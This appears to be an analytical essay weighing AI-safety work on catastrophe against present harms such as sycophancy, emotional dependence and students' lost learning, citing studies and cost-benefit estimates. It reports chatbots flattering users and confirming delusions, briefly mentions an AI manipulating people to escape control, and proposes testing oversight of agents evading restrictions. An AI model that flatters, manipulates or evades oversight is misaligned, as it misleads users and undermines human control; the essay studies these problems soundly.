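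The overlap between the two camps can also be easy to miss. In CalMatters' *Children are in the crosshairs of artificial intelligence* (2026), the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock criticises a documentary in which Tristan Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Costanza-Chock replies that families in Iran have already lost children, after missiles struck an elementary school in a war in which the US military used AI. Amnesty International said at least 168 people were killed, most of them children.

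Those deaths are not in doubt, but AI's role in them needs the same scrutiny as ChatGPT's role in Adam Raine's death. Military use of AI in a campaign doesn't show that AI selected this target, or that officers without it would have spared the school. Harris is also an awkward example of someone whose fear of the future leads them to neglect children today, because he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which backed Garcia.

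## What safety organisations have done about present harms

Safety organisations have done more about present harms than their critics usually acknowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have studied how chatbots affect their users, and OpenAI has built a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Most of the work concerns emotional dependence, flattery and persuasion, and few of these projects measured what users learned.

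### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might leave people with less control over their own lives. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that:

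- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not true to their own values;
- their actions are out of line with those values.

Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might convince them they are unsuited to other work, or lead them to put pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they care about. It might also write them a cover letter that hides their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

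A chat record rarely shows what someone values or what they do next. The researchers therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". These are the rates of severe potential:

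| What the conversation could distort | What "severe" means | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

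Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgements or used its scripts, but people who had acted on false beliefs remained satisfied. The ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users chose to send to Anthropic, so they may not be typical. AI companies use human approval to decide which answers a model should give, so if people approve of an answer before they discover its harm, the model can learn to give more like it.

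The exact rates are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The machine learning conference ICML lists *Who's in Charge?* among its 2026 papers, so reviewers outside Anthropic have examined the work, but they could not repeat the analysis on Anthropic's private data. However, Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot.

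The study offers little evidence about learning. About 38% of the conversations dealt with education or careers, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. But Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A student who knowingly hands in an essay written by Claude may have accurate beliefs and be doing what she wants, so her case might not count as disempowerment even if she learned nothing.

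### Models that flatter

Sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs. Sharma had earlier worked on a 2023 study of how training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, but very few papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection deal with it.

The strongest evidence of sycophancy's effects comes from university researchers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster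 in 51% of cases.

In an experiment that Cheng and colleagues first described in a 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half the conversations were with a version that tended to endorse the user's behaviour and half with one that did not. People who talked to the flattering version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

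The experiment measured people's intentions just after a chat, so it can't show whether fewer of them later apologised. But it fits Anthropic's finding that users approve of conversations that may not be good for them, and the researchers, who worked at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, were not selling a chatbot. The study also shows that outsiders can test a company's models without its private data. It is weaker evidence against the claim that safety research neglects present harms, because the team did not come from a safety organisation.

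### Emotional attachment

OpenAI worked with MIT on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They ran a randomised trial together, and OpenAI's staff alone analysed records of private ChatGPT conversations. The teams measured well-being by loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and signs of addiction to ChatGPT. MIT's involvement gives the trial some independence that the conversation analysis lacks.

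OpenAI has since estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate depends on what OpenAI counts as a sign of attachment. Neither this estimate nor the company's figure for users who may be considering suicide can show whether ChatGPT was the cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford dealt with that problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of Llama, an openly available model, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and designed to befriend the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.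 Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

At first, people found the friendlier versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. People were also sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, by six points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. People became most attached to the moderately friendly versions. By the researchers' measure, a typical model released in 2025 is mildly friendly, so the finding is relevant to ordinary assistants as well as companion apps.

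The month of conversations did not noticeably improve people's psychological or social health, but a lack of benefit is not evidence of harm. A six-point rise in sadness is also much less serious than the crises described in the lawsuits against chatbot makers. The volunteers were adults who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day. A lonely 14-year-old who spends hours with one might be affected much more, but researchers could not ethically assign children to do that as a test.

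### Persuasion and the UK institute's remit

The same institute has run large experiments on persuasion. Anna Gausen, one of its researchers, says in a talk that about 77,000 people took part in its main study. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, she puts the total across all its work on influence at nearly 100,000. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with a model changed people's political views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, a difference of three to four points on a 100-point scale.

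In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute says that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But when it tested people who used AI to look up political issues, they gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. This reassuring result is one of the few from a safety organisation on whether people learn from chatbots, though looking up political issues is very different from learning algebra.

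The institute did much of this work after the government narrowed its stated remit. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing through other programmes. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair said it had concentrated on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned".

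Critics from AI ethics had reason to object, because a government safety body had just declined to focus on bias, one of their main concerns. But the body, the AI Security Institute, continued to work on everyday harms after the change. *Our Research Agenda* includes widespread overreliance on AI, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether AI's advice on health, relationships and careers improves people's well-being.

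The AI Security Institute treats lost learning as a present harm but has put its main effort elsewhere. *Navigating the uncharted*, which introduces the institute's team on risks to society, describes AI tools in schools as already "undermining learning and overwhelming educators". Yet the team's four priorities for research and grants are overreliance in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. Education is only on a further list of subjects the team would like to monitor. The team chose its priorities partly by how serious a harm could be and whether the team could track and reduce it, which may justify ranking education lower.

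### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers led by Yoshua Bengio, has a section on risks to human autonomy. Because the report summarises other people's work, it is useful here for showing what its writers thought governments should know. It covers critical thinking, emotional dependence and companion chatbots alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

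On critical thinking, they cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months with AI support. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavy users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who already think less critically may simply use AI more. In another study, 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This resembles the cognitive surrender that Marcetic and the MIT committee worry about.

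Some studies in the review link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. The review found no clear evidence that using a chatbot causes any particular mental health problem.

The section mentions students only briefly and covers homework in less detail than companion chatbots. It suggests that teaching people to use AI well could help students benefit from it without giving up their intellectual development. It also warns that children's early experience with AI may shape how their skills and habits develop. It describes no classroom trial, although the results of the Turkish maths trial had been public since 2024.

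### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI's work on young people consists more of products and policies than of published research. It had already introduced parental controls, software that estimates a user's age, and written rules for how its models should treat under-18s when it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. ChatGPT switches users to this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). It also has a Study Mode that can run on a timer.

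The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent. Some protections had got worse since the launch. The testers rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version.

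The overall rating is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and a parent might reasonably disagree with it, but the missing alerts are harder to dispute. A parent who expects a warning may pay less attention, so alerts that fail could be worse than having no alerts.

OpenAI describes Study Mode as "built for learning", but a list of features isn't evidence that teenagers learn more with it. Testing that would take a trial with unaided exams, whereas a tester can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot will roleplay. The Turkish tutor that withheld answers produced no gain, so a gain from Study Mode can't be assumed. Such a trial could also test whether teenagers keep Study Mode on when they have a deadline.

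### Who can check the companies

Critics object that AI companies study these harms while selling the products to schools and students. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reports experts' view that OpenAI has to prove it can be trusted before they accept such a product. The research gives critics a reason for suspicion, because if people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a company that trains its model to stop may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, but it also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of feedback users sent had changed.

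The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else has the data. The International AI Safety Report likewise says that limited access to real conversations prevents independent researchers from evaluating how chatbots affect people. Anthropic has also published unflattering results about itself, which counts in its favour, though outsiders can't know what any company has withheld.

This reply works well for questions about how often something happens, but less well for questions about cause. Kirk and colleagues needed only an open model and volunteers, and the testers of the teen version needed only accounts. Anthropic's software can already group and summarise conversations without showing researchers what a particular person wrote. Where private data are essential, the company could let independent researchers submit questions and publish all the results.

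### Emotional harm and learning

Safety researchers at companies and in government have run some of the largest studies of how chatbots affect people's feelings and beliefs, which is enough to reject the broad claim that the field neglects present harms. It doesn't show that such work is a large part of the field, because a few big studies are little evidence of how most researchers spend their time. Gausen calls AI's influence on people "somewhat under-discussed and under-researched" in AI safety. She argues that it deserves more attention partly because an AI system might manipulate someone into helping it escape control, so even some of the work on present harms is also meant to prevent catastrophe.

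The claim of neglect is much more accurate for learning. Anthropic's trial with Python programmers is an exception, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how students use their chatbots. But the disempowerment study largely leaves out lost skills, the OpenAI and MIT study did not count learning as part of well-being, and the UK institute has not made schools a priority. There is even less research on children, since the best experiments on attachment used adults.

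The imbalance is understandable. Companies face lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who confided in chatbots. They can also see signs of emotional dependence in conversations, but they never see the exams where lost learning shows up.

Safety teams can also reasonably leave classroom trials to universities, but they can't leave model training to them. A student who gets a finished essay the night before a deadline will probably give it a thumbs-up, much as people in Cheng's experiments preferred the chatbot that took their side. In both cases, a model trained on immediate approval can learn to give people something they may later regret. Sharma and colleagues' method could be extended to homework by adding a rating for whether students attempted the work before Claude did it. Anthropic could then check whether users give more thumbs-ups when Claude does their homework, and whether training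 it to ask for an attempt first makes them leave.

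## How the two agendas are weighed

Safety researchers may be right to neglect lost learning if preventing a catastrophe does more good. One way to compare the two is to put a money value on each. By a rough calculation, cutting the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about eleven times as much to Americans as preventing a modest learning loss among all their schoolchildren. But nobody knows whether safety research can cut the risk by that much.

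### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people in AI safety choose their work with a scheme from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It rates a problem on three things:

- importance, or how much good it would do to solve 1% of the problem;
- tractability, or what percentage of the problem 1% more researchers would solve;
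- neglectedness, or by what percentage one extra researcher would enlarge the field.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one extra researcher does. A huge problem scores zero if nobody can make progress on it, so a small problem that a few people could fix can score higher. Most of the public argument about AI is only about importance. Critics say that present harms are real and defenders say that extinction would be worse, but a researcher can't tell from either claim where another year of work would achieve more.

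### A worked comparison

American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base this figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 335,000 of about 335 million Americans, which is worth $3.35 trillion at $10 million per life.

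Estimating the harm to education takes more guesswork. American public schools have about 50 million pupils. If AI lowered their attainment by 0.1 standard deviations, a median pupil would move to the 46th percentile. If that reduced lifetime earnings by 1%, and a pupil's future earnings are worth $600,000 today, each pupil would lose $6,000, for a total of $300 billion. These round numbers are illustrative, and no trial has measured a lasting loss across a child's whole schooling.

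At $10 million a life, $300 billion is worth 30,000 lives. Preventing the entire learning loss is therefore worth as much as cutting extinction risk by about 0.009 percentage points. Here is how that figure changes with the assumptions, one at a time:

| Assumption | Value of preventing the learning loss | Equally valuable cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300 billion | 0.009 |
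| Loss of 0.19 SD, as in the Turkish trial | $570 billion | 0.017 |
| Loss of 0.37 SD, as in the Maryland trial | $1.1 trillion | 0.033 |
| Only 18% of pupils lose anything | $54 billion | 0.0016 |
| Only a tenth of the loss is preventable | $30 billion | 0.0009 |
| A life is worth $5 million | $300 billion | 0.018 |
| The lives saved are ten years away, discounted at 7% a year | $300 billion | 0.018 |

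None of these changes alone makes the learning loss worth a cut of 0.1 points, but a combination can. For example, the Maryland loss with a value of $5 million per life and a ten-year delay gives 0.13 points. The Maryland estimate is doubtful, though, because so few students there used the tutor.

The ranking is much easier to reverse by lowering the estimate of how much safety research can reduce the risk. If the research can cut the risk by only 0.005 points, preventing the whole learning loss is worth almost twice as much as that reduction. No experiment or historical record shows which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

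The comparison also changes if we compare people's work instead of whole problems. Suppose twenty people at AI companies changed how chatbots respond to homework, and this prevented 1% of the loss. Their work would be worth $3 billion, or $150 million per person. To match that average, the roughly 1,100 people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups would together have to cut extinction risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Each of them would do about twenty times as much good as someone on the homework team if they cut it by 0.1 points, but only about a fifth as much if they cut it by 0.001 points.

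These are averages, and an extra researcher usually adds less than the average because others have already taken the most promising projects. That favours moving a few people to education, but not hundreds. Hardly anyone who can retrain a chatbot is working on how chatbots handle homework, so the first few would find easy improvements, but hundreds would soon run out of them.

The same reasoning supports some work on companion chatbots. If chatbots contributed to 100 deaths a year, preventing those deaths would be worth $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the other figures. But fixing an alert that fails to reach parents might take one team a few months, so this work can be an excellent choice for the next few people even if it would be a poor choice for the entire field.

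### Future generations and people alive today

Unlike these sums, Bostrom's argument includes people who have not been born yet, and his 10^16 future lives would make any learning loss negligible. Critics who blame longtermism for the field's priorities mainly object to weighing future lives this way.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the arithmetic in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same extinction risk, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of everything afterwards is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*, whatever the risk is. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is then worth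 half a century of human life, far less than 10^16 lives.

To restore the enormous estimate, a longtermist has to believe that the danger is unusually high now and will later fall to almost nothing. Some people in AI safety believe this because they expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from other threats, which is another speculative premise. However, half a century of life for everyone on Earth is still very valuable, so Thorstad's argument barely weakens a case based on people alive today.

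In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Shulman and Thornley instead use the ordinary cost-benefit test that governments apply to road safety.

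Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then list precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using deliberately cautious values for a life and for future benefits, they value that reduction at $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

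Most of the money in this package is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow only a very small share, up to $10 billion, for AI safety and governance. By their own figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This is a small reduction, but they offer no evidence that AI safety work would achieve it. They say they don't have the space to fully defend even the 0.1-point figure.

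Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question about AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares it with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His model starts from three assumptions:

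- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

The best amount to spend in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, with no value placed on future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is zero in about a third of them, because the risk is very low or the spending achieves too little.

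These percentages seem far too high by the paper's own figures. Jones calculates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. In the March 2025 version, the benefit appears to include the effect of all ten years of spending, while the cost includes only one year. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend under the starting assumptions is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above roughly 2.4%, which is lower than the 5% a typical AI researcher gives in surveys, although the survey question didn't set a ten-year limit.

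The two papers also disagree about how much spending would reduce the risk. Under Jones's starting assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least twenty times that reduction from the same sum, spread over three kinds of catastrophe. Neither figure comes from a measurement. The papers establish that someone who cares only about people alive today can have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophe, but only if the spending works.

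A government that accepts this reasoning can fund both safety research and schools if the benefits of each exceed its costs. The ranking matters more to individual researchers, who have to choose because they have only one career.

### Guesses about probability

Public estimates of the risk vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%. It also lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers extinction by AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but says anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

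Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, see this as a reason to distrust the whole method. They work at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They point out that a probability for a coin toss comes from many tosses, whereas a probability of extinction comes from asking people about something that has never happened. Multiplying it by a very large number then makes a guess look like a calculation.

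The objection about false precision is right. But refusing to estimate the risk still involves a judgement about it, because a funder who spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were tiny or beyond anyone's control. Ranges reflect the uncertainty better than single figures, and they can still rule out some conclusions. For instance, the starting assumptions about learning can't justify closing down a field that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points.

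The objection is more damaging when it concerns the effect of safety research. Thousands of AI researchers have been asked in surveys how large the risk is, but there is nothing comparable on how much a year of safety research reduces it. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence could mean that much useful work remains, or that the current work isn't reducing the risk. Jacob Coxon's complaint that safety work cannot withstand competition points to the second reading.

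Safety research could even increase the danger. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product, and better products bring in money for more powerful models. The research could then fail to reduce extinction risk, or could raise it, however large the stakes. This worry applies mainly to research that companies can turn into products, and much less to independent tests of whether a company can contain its models.

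### What money leaves out

Müller and Spielkamp also object that cost-benefit analysis cannot account for rights or values such as dignity and autonomy. On their view, a large enough benefit elsewhere cannot cancel out the violation of someone's basic rights. They add that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. That is true of arguments based on trillions of future lives, but Shulman and Thornley's test measures both kinds of harm on the same scale. The test still doesn't resolve the objection about rights, because it assigns a monetary value to everything.

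Earnings are an especially poor measure of learning. If AI takes over most paid work, a pupil's skills may stop affecting her income, and a calculation based on earnings would show no loss even if she could barely read. But her ability to judge an argument, follow the news or enjoy a novel would matter as much as before.

The calculation also measures the two harms differently. It values a life at what people would pay to keep it, about seventeen times the $600,000 in earnings, but it values learning only by earnings. Suppose the learning loss took away 1% of what makes a pupil's life worth living, not just 1% of her income. Each pupil's loss would be valued at $100,000, and the total would be $5 trillion, more than the value of the 0.1-point cut in extinction risk. That figure is surely too high for a small fall in test scores, but it means that a decision about what learning is for can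 reverse the ranking, which no single change in the table could do.

A company that sells a chatbot to students has a duty not to damage their learning, whatever else its staff are working on. A drug company can't excuse an unsafe painkiller by pointing out that its best scientists are looking for a cure for cancer. This duty gives Anthropic and OpenAI a good reason to study how their chatbots affect homework, but it doesn't apply to an independent researcher who sells nothing to students or schools.

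### Children and short forecasts

The contrast between children's present problems and humanity's distant ones holds only if catastrophe is a long way off. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". A child who was five then would be nine in 2030 and fifteen at the end of the ten years Hubinger had in mind.

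In *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report, Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs, read the warnings on her phone a block from the school where she had just dropped off her four-year-old. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. One parent's reaction can't show how common the fear is, but it explains why the argument changed in September 2026, because someone who thinks her own children might die doesn't need longtermism to care about extinction.

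The numbers support her reasoning if the forecasts are anywhere near right. For 50 million American pupils, a 0.1% chance of extinction during their childhood would mean 50,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% would mean more than 5 million. A critic who wants the field to put children first therefore can't set extinction aside without arguing that the forecasts are wrong or that safety research doesn't help.

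Schooling still matters under short forecasts. Even on Hubinger's figure, today's pupils could have a nearly 90% chance of growing up, and those who do will have to live with the education they received.

Expectations about how soon AI will become dangerous affect which projects are worth starting. A ten-year study of children who learned to write with chatbots would finish too late to help anyone if catastrophe came in five years, while a change to how a chatbot handles homework could help within months. Slow safety research has the same problem. People who expect AI to become dangerous soon should therefore prefer quick projects in both agendas, and they might prefer some quick projects on learning to theoretical safety work that needs decades.

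### Lost skill as a route to catastrophe

Another argument against the division is that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the money on things they want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so even harsh rulers have a reason to keep the population reasonably healthy and educated.

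If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Elections and consumer choice would still exist, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies might, like an oil state, depend less on its citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Losses in one area would then cause losses in others, as companies used their profits to influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete plan that would.

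This seems to give safety researchers a reason to care about education outsourcing, but lost skill is only a small part of the argument. It appears mainly as "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they and their employers stop paying for training in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. States might also invest less in public education once they no longer need an educated workforce.

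In both cases people lose skills because AI has made those skills less valuable, or because they expect it to. Critics mostly describe the reverse order, in which students lose skills first and society becomes dependent on AI as a result. The difference matters for policy because protecting skills in school could help a lot if skills are what keep people in charge. If the main cause is instead that AI is cheaper than people, even very well-educated graduates could lose their jobs and influence, and better homework rules would do little to prevent it.

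Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the two reviews of safety and ethics papers, makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper sets out the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks that Hazra and colleagues also use. Accumulative risks arise when harms that people usually call ethical or social build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms she has in mind as manipulation, threats to security and reliable knowledge, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Lost learning is not on the list. It could make people easier to manipulate, but someone would have to demonstrate that link.

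Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts leave out resistance. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, because they include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. In practice people notice what a technology is doing to them, and they organise, pass laws or refuse to use it. This is already happening in education, where Princeton, for example, has returned to supervised examinations.

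Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that competition puts those who resist at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. This argument is convincing for companies and armies but less so for schools, because a university with supervised exams may well attract employers who want to know what graduates can do. Schools might therefore be one of the easier places to stop the process, even if it doesn't start there.

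The evidence linking lost skill to catastrophe covers only the first step, which is that people who rely on AI become worse at checking it. The studies of clinicians and programmers and the experiments on cognitive surrender make this step plausible.

Nobody has shown that such losses make an institution less able to control its AI systems, or that weaker schooling leads to weaker institutions within a few decades. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence, including some for education, but report no results. Nobody has seriously estimated how likely this route to catastrophe is, either.

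Even a weak link between lost learning and existential catastrophe would matter. If lost learning raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and we valued that increase the same as an equal increase in extinction risk, the harm would be worth $335 billion, more than all the lost earnings in the worked example. But no study could detect an effect that small, so critics can't win the argument with it, just as longtermists can't win it with a guess about trillions of future lives.

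Timing makes it difficult to use both challenges to the division at once. If catastrophe is likely within ten years, most of today's schoolchildren could be among its victims, but few of them will be old enough to supervise AI systems before it happens. The skills that matter in that case are those of people who already build and oversee these systems. The children's lost skills would matter to humanity's control over AI mainly if the danger takes longer to arrive, by which time they would be adults.

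Researchers could test now whether learning with AI makes engineers worse at overseeing it. They could randomly assign trainee engineers to learn with or without AI assistance for several months, then have them review an AI agent's work containing deliberate errors and attempts to get around the agent's restrictions. If those who learned with AI missed more of these problems, that would support Shen and Tamkin's concern that lost skills make AI harder to oversee.
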